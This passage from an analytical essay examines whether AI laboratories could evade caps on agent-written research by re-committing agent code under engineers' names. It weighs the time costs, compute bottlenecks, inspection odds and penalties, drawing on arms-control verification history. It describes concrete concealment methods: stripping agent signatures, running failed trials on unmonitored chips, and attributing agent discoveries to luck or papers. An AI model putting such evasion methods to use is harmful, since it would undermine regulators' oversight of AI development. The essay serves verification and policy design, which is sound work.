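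Earlier results were more mixed. He et al. cite experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, and a trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower. The leading models have improved a good deal since April, so gains today are probably larger, but a laboratory deciding whether to cheat can't assume it would gain the agents' full raw speed.

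Most of the difference is human time. If the agents at that firm were as fast as in the example, a doubling of output would mean that people were spending about 36 per cent of the old working time on prompting, checking and correcting. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, gives some idea of where that time goes. In it, 21 per cent of respondents named the effort of prompting and steering the agent, and 18 per cent named the effort of verifying its output, which sometimes took more time than the agent saved.

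Copying at *c* = 0.01 lowers a speed-up of 2 to 1.96, *c* = 0.1 lowers it to 1.67, *c* = 0.3 to 1.25, and *c* = 0.5 to 1, which is no gain. A laboratory with a modest speed-up therefore loses a smaller proportion of its speed to the same relay time than one with a large speed-up, but it takes much less relay time to make cheating slower than honest work.

Some relay time would replace work that staff do anyway. An engineer who reads every line the agent writes has already done most of the study needed to answer an auditor's questions, so the hour in the last row of the table might shrink to ten minutes. Laboratories whose engineers have stopped reading the code would need the full hour, and the Selsam remark quoted earlier suggests that this is common.

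Review by colleagues is harder to predict. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a company that analyses data from engineering teams. In 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 per cent and the teams completed only 21 per cent more tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that by May 2026 review time, bugs and incidents in a Faros panel of 22,000 developers had all grown several times faster than the gains. If review is the slow step, hidden agent work waits in the same queue as other work, and three minutes of copying adds little delay.

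A laboratory could instead let the review lapse. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. A false approval takes a few seconds and would look like most other approvals in such a repository.

### Volume

Relaying one change through a human takes little time, but the delays add up because agents write so much code. According to Anthropic's updated stock-market prospectus, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution or explain how much of the code ships without human changes.

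The news reports don't give the 2024 level either. If we assume it was 100 lines a day, the figure is now 4,500. At 160 minutes per 1,000 lines, re-typing them would take 12 hours a day, not counting the time spent directing agents. If the old level was 20 lines, re-typing would take 2.4 hours, or nearly a third of a working day.

Copying 4,500 lines by hand would take three and three-quarter hours, assuming three minutes a commit and 60 lines in each, the median for Claude Code in Horikawa and colleagues' data. Software could do the copying in almost no time, and an agent running on an engineer's own machine commits under the engineer's name anyway. Somebody would still have to set the tools to leave out the agent's signature everywhere, and a company-wide setting like that is itself evidence of the concealment.

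According to *Vibe Coding*, the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that agents wrote entirely. Stripe isn't bound by any limit and has no reason to hide them, but its volume can be used to estimate how much labor concealment would take. Copying that many pull requests at three minutes each would take 65 hours a week, or fewer than two full-time employees. Staging them at 15 minutes each would take 325 hours, or about eight employees, and studying each for an hour would take 1,300 hours, or more than 30 employees. A large company could easily pay for the first and probably the second.

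### How much code a person can plausibly claim

Even without a keystroke log, an inspector could doubt that somebody wrote 4,500 lines in a day. Suppose the laboratory therefore never lets an engineer appear to write more than twice the 2024 amount. Since output is now 45 times the 2024 level, the laboratory could put only about 4 per cent (2/45) of the current volume under its engineers' names. As long as the increase is 45-fold, this percentage doesn't depend on how many lines engineers wrote in 2024.

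An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day could show 200 under their own name. If the cap allowed agents to write 20 per cent of the lines, the laboratory could declare another 50 as agent work, for a total of 250 per engineer. An honest laboratory whose engineers still wrote 100 lines a day could declare 25, for a total of 125. Cheating would double the code the laboratory could commit, but the total would still be about one-eighteenth of what its agents could have supplied.

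Retyping takes little time at this level. Even if agents wrote all 200 of the lines under the engineer's name, it would take about half an hour. Unless the laboratory finds more names, the amount of code one person could believably write limits output long before typing speed does. To commit all 4,500 lines at 200 a person, the laboratory would need 22 or 23 names for every engineer it has now. It would have to pay all those people, and many of them would learn the secret.

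The share of code that people could plausibly have written is falling quickly. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Twice the 2024 rate was then 25 per cent of the total, and three months later it was 4 per cent. That implies a more than fivefold rise in output in three months, which is so large that Anthropic may have counted differently the two times. But even if the true rise was smaller, the gap between what agents write and what people could plausibly have written is growing.

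Twice the old rate may also be generous. The engineers in the study by He and colleagues needed ten months and unlimited AI tools to double their pull requests. It would be remarkable for a team to claim that it had doubled its pull requests without agents in the month after a cap took effect.

This ceiling does not apply to all useful code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research about an earlier period, put AI's share of the lines merged at Anthropic at about 50 per cent, and probably closer to 90 per cent if every useful script was counted, even those that ran only once. An engineer can run a script once and delete it without committing it under any name. An inspector who has only the repository would miss such scripts, but they would still appear in session logs and cluster job records.

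Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Forty lines that shorten every training run by a tenth may speed up research more than the other 4,460 written that day, and a laboratory that could hide only 4 per cent of the lines would choose carefully which ones to hide.

### Whether research waits for people or for chips

The analysis so far has treated human time as the main constraint. In AI research, the limit may instead be computing power, because ideas have to be tested and large tests need a lot of it.

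Suppose an engineer's share of a cluster can run two large experiments a day, and hiding the agent's part in each takes 90 minutes. The engineer can do this in three hours while earlier jobs are still running, so the chips are never idle and concealment doesn't slow the research. If the same share could run 20 small experiments a day, hiding the agent's part in all of them would take 30 hours. In an eight-hour day the engineer could keep up with about five, and three-quarters of the experiments would have to wait.

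Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, computing power and researchers' labour are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more labour, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. If it is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour adds little without extra chips, and at zero it adds nothing.

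Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depended on how they measured computing power. When they treated it as a plain input, the estimate was 2.58, which makes it a strong substitute for labour. When they instead counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models a laboratory could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make computing power and labour perfect complements.

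Both results come from the same history. The price of a unit of computing fell sharply compared with wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller part of their spending, which looks like substitution of computing for people. But the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages did. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with people.

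The equation that Whitfill and Wu use for research effort also shows what their disagreement means for relay time. With *K* for computing power, *L* for labour and σ for the elasticity, and with equal weight on the two inputs (an assumption made here for simplicity), research effort is

*F* = (½ *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In the next table, *K* stays at 1 and *L* is the speed-up from the earlier formula. An effort of 1 is the laboratory's effort without agents.

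| Relay time *c* | Labour speed-up | Effort if substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Effort if mild complements (σ = 0.5) | Effort if perfect complements (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 1 |

If the two inputs are substitutes, a relay time of 0.1 removes about 45 per cent of what the agents added, and 0.3 removes about three-quarters. If they are mild complements, the losses are about a fifth at 0.1 and half at 0.3. Relaying slows research least in the laboratories that gain least from agents. In the last column it causes no loss, but only because the agents' labour added nothing.

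Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each laboratory spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the training total, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the estimates, especially the second, could be badly wrong. Their data also end before agents did much research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model, treats research tasks as complements and acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves that question to future work.

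Researchers are also split on how much human time limits progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of them. One participant thought that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries. If so, an hour an engineer spends relaying agents' work would be cheap compared with an idle cluster. But a scientist at a leading company called human time "a very key constraint on progress". A professor expected companies to try by all means to remove people from the research cycle once agents could run all of it, whereas concealment would put people back into that cycle.

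Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, so the counts are at most a rough guide to opinion. Toner and colleagues, whose workshop met in July 2025, concluded that evidence might not settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. For example, one observer may see a task that agents can't do as a lasting barrier, while another sees a missing piece of software.

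Recent measurements haven't settled it either. IFP, a US think tank that works on innovation policy, reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows a steeper rise in capabilities with its Mythos models. Independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If agents are writing most of the code and progress hasn't accelerated, something other than coding is limiting research. If the limit is chips, relaying slows research very little, but if it is people's judgement about what to try next, the hours that good researchers spend rehearsing a false history slow it a lot.

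Relay time also slows research less if adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for a penalty when many researchers work at once, since they duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If the penalty were severe enough that progress grew only with the square root of effort, a labour speed-up of 6.9 would speed up research by a factor of 2.6, and relay time of 0.1 would lower that to 2.0. The loss would be 23 per cent instead of 41.

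The other is the time it takes to build a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how an improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. It defines a number similar to the reproduction number for infections. Above 1, each gain produces a larger gain in the next round of development, and below 1 the gains fade. When research is already very fast, more labour hardly helps, because improvements can compound only as quickly as successor models appear. If the number is 2, an advantage doubles at most once per development cycle. Relay time would then matter little, but the waiting built into staged editing could matter a lot if it lengthened the cycle from six months to seven.

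Burtsev's number also depends on the fraction of possible gains that gets through the development process, and he lists human review among the things that can reduce that fraction. Suppose a laboratory's number is 1.2 and concealment blocks a fifth of the gains. The number falls to 0.96, and improvements that would have compounded now die away. This is a model's behaviour with invented inputs, but it illustrates how a modest loss could have a large effect.

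For now, how much concealment slows research probably varies between teams in the same laboratory. Teams that run very large experiments spend much of their time waiting for chips, and could hide their agents' part while they wait. Teams that test many small ideas are more likely to be waiting for people, so having people relay the agents' code would slow them down. A ban on undeclared agents would slow these teams more than the first group, whether they obeyed it or evaded it.

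### Costs that don't appear as relay time

A false commit history misleads the laboratory's own agents, which often read past commits to learn why code looks as it does. In the staged history described earlier, the laboratory wrote a message for inspectors that described 8 loaders as "the fastest setting tried", though nobody tried any others. An agent asked to speed up the same code a month later could take that as a test result and leave the setting alone, and the laboratory might lose a few per cent of its training speed.

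A lab could recover the information lost through false attribution by keeping a second, accurate commit history for its agents. But a whistleblower could then prove the concealment with a single file.

Concealment also makes debugging harder. When a training run fails at night, the person on call normally looks up who wrote the code and asks them, but the named author of re-committed code may know little about it. Chan and colleagues expect people who do less hands-on work to lose the detailed understanding of a codebase that they need to find errors, and He and colleagues cite similar findings on what the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls cognitive and intent debt. This loss also occurs with openly declared agent code, but in that case the person on call can see from the signature that an agent wrote it and open the session log. When the code is committed under a human name, the log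 may still exist, but opening it while repairing the commit would link the two in the company's records.

Even if few changes cause trouble later, the extra time spent investigating them can exceed the time spent on concealment. Suppose one change in 20 later needs investigation, and the missing connection to the log adds four hours each time. That averages 12 minutes a change, four times as long as copying took, and lowers the speed-up in the five-hour example from 6.5 to 5.1. Capable agents would reduce the delay, since they can quickly work out what a piece of code does. They would find it harder to recover what the first agent had tried and abandoned, and might repeat its failed experiments.

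The concealment also slows colleagues. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55 per cent of the 299 people who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. False names would leave such people guessing more often about who wrote what. A reviewer who believes a trusted engineer wrote a change may also check it less carefully than a change marked as an agent's, and miss errors that surface later in an expensive run.

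The effect on staff is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has measured how engineers react to signing work they didn't do. The work would be dull for people whose job, as Montoro describes Anthropic's account of it, is increasingly to direct and review. They would also have to lie, possibly at the risk of prosecution. If ten engineers out of 500 resigned in a year, the direct effect on speed would be small. The remaining staff would need about 31 minutes instead of 30 for the human part of the five-hour job, assuming that those who left were no better than average. They might well be better, since people with the most other offers find it easiest to leave, and each of them would know about the concealment.

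## Whether the cost removes the reason to cheat

Relay time usually removes only part of what a laboratory gains from hidden agents. A laboratory deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the remaining gain against the risk of getting caught and against other ways of getting the same speed. Arms control officials have faced a similar question since the 1970s, because no treaty lets inspectors see everything.

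### The case that the evasion limits itself

The methods that hide an agent's work best are also the slowest, so a laboratory that cheats carefully gains less than one that cheats quickly and leaves a lot of evidence. If careful cheating is slow enough, the other parties may be able to tolerate it.

Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, argued that a "double bind" deterred the Soviet Union from cheating on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. He testified that any cheating small enough to go unnoticed would be too small to matter militarily, and any cheating large enough to matter would become visible in time for the United States to respond. *The politics of verification* (1985), a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes this testimony.

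The best-known statement of this standard came from Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, in his 1988 testimony on the INF Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (2010), on a later treaty, reproduces his definition. Verification is effective if the United States would detect any move beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way" early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". By this definition, verification fails if inspectors discover the cheating after the cheater has what it wanted, or if they discover it early but nobody can do anything about it.

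Nitze accepted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but said it could keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk", according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony. Without test flights, its commanders would trust the missiles less each year. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* adds that the Soviet Union could not train troops to use the missiles, or maintain their bases, without the United States noticing.

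To apply Nitze's standard to research, inspectors need a measure of significance. One possible measure is a cheater's lead over a laboratory that obeys the limit. If the cheater works *v* times as fast, its lead after *t* months is (*v* − 1) × *t* months of ordinary progress, so it reaches a lead of *L* months after *L*/(*v* − 1) months. The next table treats a six-month lead as significant. It assumes that inspectors visit monthly and have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cheating on each visit, and that governments need three months to respond. All these figures are illustrative.

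| Cheater's research speed | Months to gain a six-month lead | Chance of detection by then | Chance of detection with three months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 30 | 96% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 0% |

On these assumptions, Brown's argument works well against slow cheating. A laboratory working 1.2 times as fast as its honest rivals would almost certainly get caught before its lead mattered, while one working twice as fast would probably escape detection. If extra labour adds little without extra chips, the most careful concealment in the last section left a laboratory working about 1.4 times as fast as its rivals. Its lead would take about 16 months to matter, giving inspectors an 81 per cent chance of catching it first.

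### Where the double bind fails

The table gives every cheater the same monthly chance of getting caught, but a slow cheater disguises fewer changes and can take more care over each one. If the monthly chance is instead proportional to the extra speed, it might be 1 per cent at a speed of 1.1, 5 per cent at 1.5 and 10 per cent at 2. The chance of detection before the lead reaches six months is then 45, 46 and 47 per cent, almost the same at each speed, because a slower cheater runs less risk each month but needs more months.

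The double bind therefore works only if the evidence of cheating grows faster than the gain from it. That was probably true of missiles, since a large force needs factories, bases and crews. It is partly true of re-committing, because more people learn the secret as the volume grows. But a laboratory can limit the volume by hiding only its most valuable changes.

Brown could also assume that one extra missile made little difference. SALT II allowed each side 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, so one more added less than 0.05 per cent. But inspectors can't judge how significant a violation is by counting lines of code, because one short change may be trivial and another as valuable as the transformer.

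In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition but added that inspectors should be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk (Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). This standard suits re-committing better, because a single false author name is trivial but several hundred from the same team suggest that somebody organised them. SIPRI describes a "legalistic" school that went further and regarded every breach as a test of resolve. Its members feared that if a country overlooked small breaches, it would lose credibility when it complained about large ones.

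Inspectors who pursue every small breach raise more false alarms. Hafemeister reviewed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that the US government had listed, including errors in the declared data and missiles parked briefly outside the agreed sites. He attributed most to sloppiness and disputes over procedure, and judged none militarily significant. Over the same period the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. Treating each lapse as deliberate cheating could have wrecked a treaty that was working.

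Honest laboratories would have many more lapses than that because of neglected settings. Inspectors could let them correct the record, but also keep a count and investigate if a team kept making the same mistake after inspectors had pointed it out.

### A thousand trials and fifty lines

The strongest objection to the idea that evasion limits itself is that little of the agents' work has to pass through a person's account. Most experiments fail, and nobody needs to commit the code from those. Agents might try 1,000 changes to a training program and find 20 that help, each about 50 lines long. If a person would have needed an hour for each trial, the agents have saved 1,000 hours. Hiding the 20 successes at 90 minutes each, the slowest method considered earlier, takes 30 hours, or 3 per cent of the time saved. Copying them at three minutes each takes one hour.

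The limit on how much code a person can plausibly claim to have written hardly matters here either, because those 20 changes total 1,000 lines. An engineer could believably write that much in a few weeks.

Several research systems published in 2026 work this way. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents improved the code of nanochat, a small open-source project for training language models. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on one H100 chip, and the agents scored the resulting model on how well it predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The teams cut the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, which took less than three hours of chip time, while a single agent needed 65 experiments to do the same. The improved code can contain only the changes that survived those 34 trials. In another test, a single agent starting from code that was already good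 made 100 attempts and kept none of them, so there was nothing to commit.

The surviving change can be as small as one number. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents that spent several days on research and often experimented outside the training program. Some simulated a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model during training, on made-up data. Others calculated the best coefficients for an optimizer before starting a training run. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran about six times as many of these side experiments per training run as it did when working through Claude Code. An engineer could type in a better coefficient in seconds and say it was a lucky guess.

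The engineer might not even need to claim luck. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) improved all three of their public starting recipes with no human help during the search, partly by applying known techniques. An engineer who committed one of those changes could say they had read about it in a paper, and show the paper.

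These systems need little equipment. The agents in *RSI-Master* (2026) had 12 hours and one H100 to improve a small language model by further training, so an engineer could start such a search in the evening and read the result the next morning. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) concludes that with agents like these, computing power, not researchers' time, limits the rate of discovery. If so, relaying a few results through a person would barely slow the research.

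But these experiments used small models and could be scored quickly and reliably. Much of the research at a leading laboratory concerns questions that a five-minute run can't answer, and people may still have to decide which questions are worth asking. The gap between the number of trials run and the number of lines committed will be widest for problems like nanochat.

The failed trials also leave evidence if they run on monitored chips. A thousand five-minute runs take about 83 chip-hours, which a data centre with 10,000 chips uses in 30 seconds. Inspectors who look only at total usage will miss the trials, but a list of individual jobs would show 1,000 entries. A careful cheater would run the trials on unmonitored chips, so the official list would contain only the successes.

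Inspectors could look for people who succeed too often. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, analysed public logs of agents improving machine-learning code. The share of changes that helped fell from 70 per cent in the first two rounds to 43 per cent from the sixth round on, as the easy improvements ran out. At a success rate of 70 per cent, about 3 in 100 runs of ten changes would succeed every time. At 43 per cent, about 1 in 4,600 would. An engineer with such a run might be very good, or might have failed repeatedly on a laptop first, so inspectors would need to know the usual success rate at the same laboratory before drawing any conclusion. A run of successes may also become weaker evidence over time. Ji and Ding raised the accuracy of the agents' late judgements to 83.5 per cent by having them compare ideas and consult a record of similar attempts before running anything.

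### How many chips the research needs

A cheater who moves the trials elsewhere needs computing power to run them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimated how much such research takes. He listed the new training methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the three earlier models they were based on. For each method, he added up the arithmetic operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the capacity of the chips used. The models in the transformer paper were trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a much older and slower chip than the H100.

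As mentioned earlier, he estimates that about half of the methods needed fewer than eight H100s. About half needed less than 10²¹ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a single chip could do that many in about 12 days. According to a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about two-thirds needed fewer than 16 H100s. A group of 16 is the largest that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, and it cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI therefore estimates that the proposed chip controls alone would stop only about a third of such innovations.

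Barnett's figures are probably lower than what a cheater would need. They include only the experiments in the original papers, so they leave out abandoned attempts and the tests that Meta and DeepSeek presumably ran before using the methods. For some methods, the papers gave too little information to calculate a figure.

Many ideas also have to be tested at large scale. Scher cites an interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as evidence that many ideas do well in small experiments and poorly in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), where *C* is the computing power that the old method uses. The new method reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). A method might have an *f* of 0.9 at 10²⁰ operations and 3 at 10²⁴. It would look slightly worse than the old method in a small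 test, so a laboratory with only a few chips would discard it, although it would cut the computing power needed for a large training run by two-thirds. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports techniques of this kind, which harm small models and help only with more computing power.

Like a Soviet general with hidden missiles, a secret research group therefore can't be sure that its best ideas work unless it runs large tests. Those tests need thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. Under a topic rule, the group can't simply borrow a declared laboratory's chips, because inspectors would review the training code and notice an unfamiliar method.

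Under an authorship rule, the engineer whose name is on the fifty lines can legally test them in the open on the laboratory's biggest cluster, because nothing forbids the method and the records list a human designer. The need for large-scale testing therefore makes a secret site less useful, but it hardly hinders a declared laboratory that falsifies authorship. If anything, it makes falsifying authorship more attractive than running a secret site.

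The large tests do help inspectors decide where to look. A laboratory might run thousands of small experiments in a quarter but only a few large ones, because those are expensive. Inspectors can't interview the author of every commit, but they could interview the supposed designer of every method that reached a large test and search the session logs for that method. The most important changes would then get the closest scrutiny, even if they were only a few lines long.

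### The cheater's other options

A state could instead set up a secret site where agents think up ideas and test them. Scher regards such sites as the hardest problem for verification. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement. Ten thousand would be enough to run thousands of small experiments at once.

If a state's secret site is too small for the largest tests, the state has to bring the site's results back to a declared laboratory, where somebody must commit them. The state may therefore need to commit work under false names as well.

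A laboratory could also keep the agents' work out of the repository. Agents could analyse results, suggest experiments and write throwaway scripts, and the staff could then write the permanent code themselves. This might be legal under a cap on AI-written code. It would violate a cap on AI-led work, but the author field would be accurate, so inspectors would have no false commit to point to. Writing the code would take staff time, but not much if the valuable changes are short.

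Lobbying for a looser definition is safer than any of these, because it is legal. A company would have plenty to argue about. According to IFP, "pacing", the July letter's word for limiting automated research, could cover many different policies, and IFP's own proposal leaves the thresholds for later analysis. MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. IFP would encourage companies to move resources from risky automated research to applications and safety work, and much research on making models cheaper to train could pass as research on applications. With such an exemption, a company's agents could commit that work under their own names, and nobody would lose time on relaying.

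The Senate report used similar reasoning about New START, a 2010 treaty on US and Russian nuclear forces. Russia could openly build up some of the forces that it might otherwise have hidden, so it had "a perfectly legal alternative" and little incentive to cheat. But a looser definition applies to everyone, so it lets a company go faster without putting it ahead of its competitors. Cheating still gives it an advantage over those who obey.

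Re-committing is most attractive to a company when the limit is strict, a rival is close behind and lobbying would take too long. The company would have to be close enough to its cap that it needed to hide only a few changes, and its research would have to depend on its own large clusters, so that it couldn't move the work to a secret site. It probably has no hidden chips, and would be reluctant to copy its best model onto them if it did. If the rule covers only AI-written code, such a company would do better to let agents do the thinking and have its engineers write the code.

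A state that has thousands of hidden chips and wants fully automated research would prefer a secret site, because a declared laboratory could hide only a small part of such an effort. A state might choose re-committing if it lacked the chips, needed a declared laboratory's clusters to test results from a secret site, or wanted only a modest advantage without leaving the agreement. If inspectors found agent-written code under an engineer's name, the government could also blame the engineer, whereas it would have to explain an undeclared data centre itself.

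### The decision to cheat

A simple formula shows how the gain, the penalty and the chance of detection combine. Let *B* be what the cheater gains if nobody finds out, *P* the penalty if somebody does, and *D* the chance of detection over the whole period. If a cheater who gets caught loses the gain and pays the penalty, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − *D*) × *B* − *D* × *P*

This is positive, so that cheating pays, when

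*B*/*P* > *D*/(1 − *D*)

If inspectors visit 12 times and each visit independently has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, the chance that they miss it every time is 0.9¹², or 0.28. *D* is therefore 0.72, and cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 2.5 times the penalty. If a lead over competitors were worth $1 billion to a company, a penalty of about $400 million would be enough to deter cheating.

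| Chance of detection per inspection | *D* after 12 inspections | Cheating pays if *B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.27 × *P* |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.85 × *P* |
| 10% | 0.72 | 2.5 × *P* |
| 20% | 0.93 | 13.6 × *P* |

Concealment reduces *B*, the gain from cheating. If relaying removed 45 per cent of the gain, as in one of the last section's examples, cheating would be worthwhile only if the original gain were more than 4.6 times the penalty, instead of 2.5 times. Concealment would therefore change the decision only for laboratories whose original gain fell between those two multiples. If the laboratory can pick out the fifty lines that worked, relaying removes much less of the gain, and the range almost disappears.

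The formula also assumes that getting caught removes the gain. Inspectors can't undo six months of faster research, and the laboratory will still have the better model and know how it was trained. If the laboratory keeps half the gain after detection, cheating is worthwhile once *B* exceeds 1.1 times *P*. If it keeps all the gain, the threshold falls to 0.72 times *P*. This is why Nitze's definition requires a response that takes away the benefit. A regulator could come closer to meeting that requirement by forbidding the laboratory to use or sell any model trained with the disguised work, though the engineers would still remember what they had learned.

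Arms control analysts doubted that such calculations could settle much. SIPRI called game-theory models of cheating "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because they leave out so much. It also said there was no objective way to decide how high the chance of detection should be. Some people wanted 90 per cent, while others thought 30 per cent would deter a potential violator. Under this formula, cheating is worthwhile at 30 per cent if the gain exceeds 0.43 times the penalty, and at 90 per cent if it exceeds nine times the penalty. Anyone content with 30 per cent must therefore have expected the penalty to be more than twice the gain.

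### Whether the inspections are independent

Multiplying the chances of escaping detection at each stage is an old method. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Milburn and Watman considered a secret Soviet attempt to build a new weapon, which would have to go unnoticed during development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, its chance of missing all four would be about 6 per cent.

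Those stages leave quite different evidence, such as missile flights, busy factories and new silos, whereas twelve monthly inspections of the same repository are more alike. A staged history that fools an inspector in January will probably work again in February. Suppose half of all concealment schemes are invisible to the inspectors' method, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance of discovery at each visit. The average chance per visit is still 10 per cent, but *D* falls from 0.72 to 0.47, and cheating is worthwhile if the gain exceeds 0.87 times the penalty. If every visit were certain to have the same result as the first, *D* would be only 0.10.

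Using different methods would help more than repeating the same one. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, three based on equipment in or near the chips and three on people. If each had a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the six together would give a *D* of 0.74, slightly better than the 12 inspections. But the three that depend on people are likely to fail together if a state has frightened everyone into silence.

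Records that the laboratory can't alter make later inspections more useful. With daily fingerprints of the session logs, a better matching program could expose in June a false commit that passed inspection in January. A cheater can't calculate *D* because he can't know what methods inspectors will have later. This will make some cheaters more cautious, but a confident one may assume that *D* is low.

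### Whether anyone would impose the penalty

Courts can fine companies, and prosecutors can charge the people who signed false statements. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort going into banned frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. An authorship rule would probably have a weaker effect, because the research itself would remain legal and respectable, and an engineer might see putting a human name on agent-written code as a technicality. Shareholders would bear a $400 million fine, not the manager who ordered the cheating, so a smaller fine combined with personal liability for that manager, including prison, might deter more.

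No court can punish a state in the same way. In a working paper on nuclear verification, Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. According to the Senate report, when the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publish the evidence and prepare for a possible attack. Publicity did some good, since the Soviet Union later admitted building a radar that violated another treaty and corrected the breach.

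The INF Treaty shows how slow a response can be. The United States raised a suspected violation with Russia in 2013, and Russia denied it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Trump administration was still reviewing how to respond in 2017. The United States left the treaty in 2019, but this also freed Russia from the limit, so it did little to penalize a country that wanted the missiles.

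If other states would act on only one in four proven violations, and the cheater kept its gain the rest of the time, the effective *D* in the 12-inspection example would fall from 0.72 to 0.18. Cheating would then be worthwhile if the gain exceeded about a fifth of the penalty. The unanimity rule in the draft agreement could reduce the chance of action against the United States or China to nearly zero.

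MIRI expects much tougher enforcement. It thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten cheaters with sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of their AI infrastructure. That could deter a government from building a secret data centre, but few people would believe a threat to bomb a laboratory because an engineer had committed forty lines of an agent's code under their own name. A threat has to be roughly proportionate to the offence to be credible, so the harshest penalties probably wouldn't apply to re-committing.

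Smaller responses are more believable. Milburn and Watman, writing about SALT II, suggested that the United States could threaten to break only the restriction that the Soviet Union appeared to be breaking. According to the Senate report, Russia had less to gain from cheating on New START because the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles. A country that suspected false authorship abroad could raise its own cap on agents' work by a similar amount until the other side opened its records. That would cancel much of the cheater's lead without anyone's agreement, but both countries would then be automating research faster than the limit was meant to allow.
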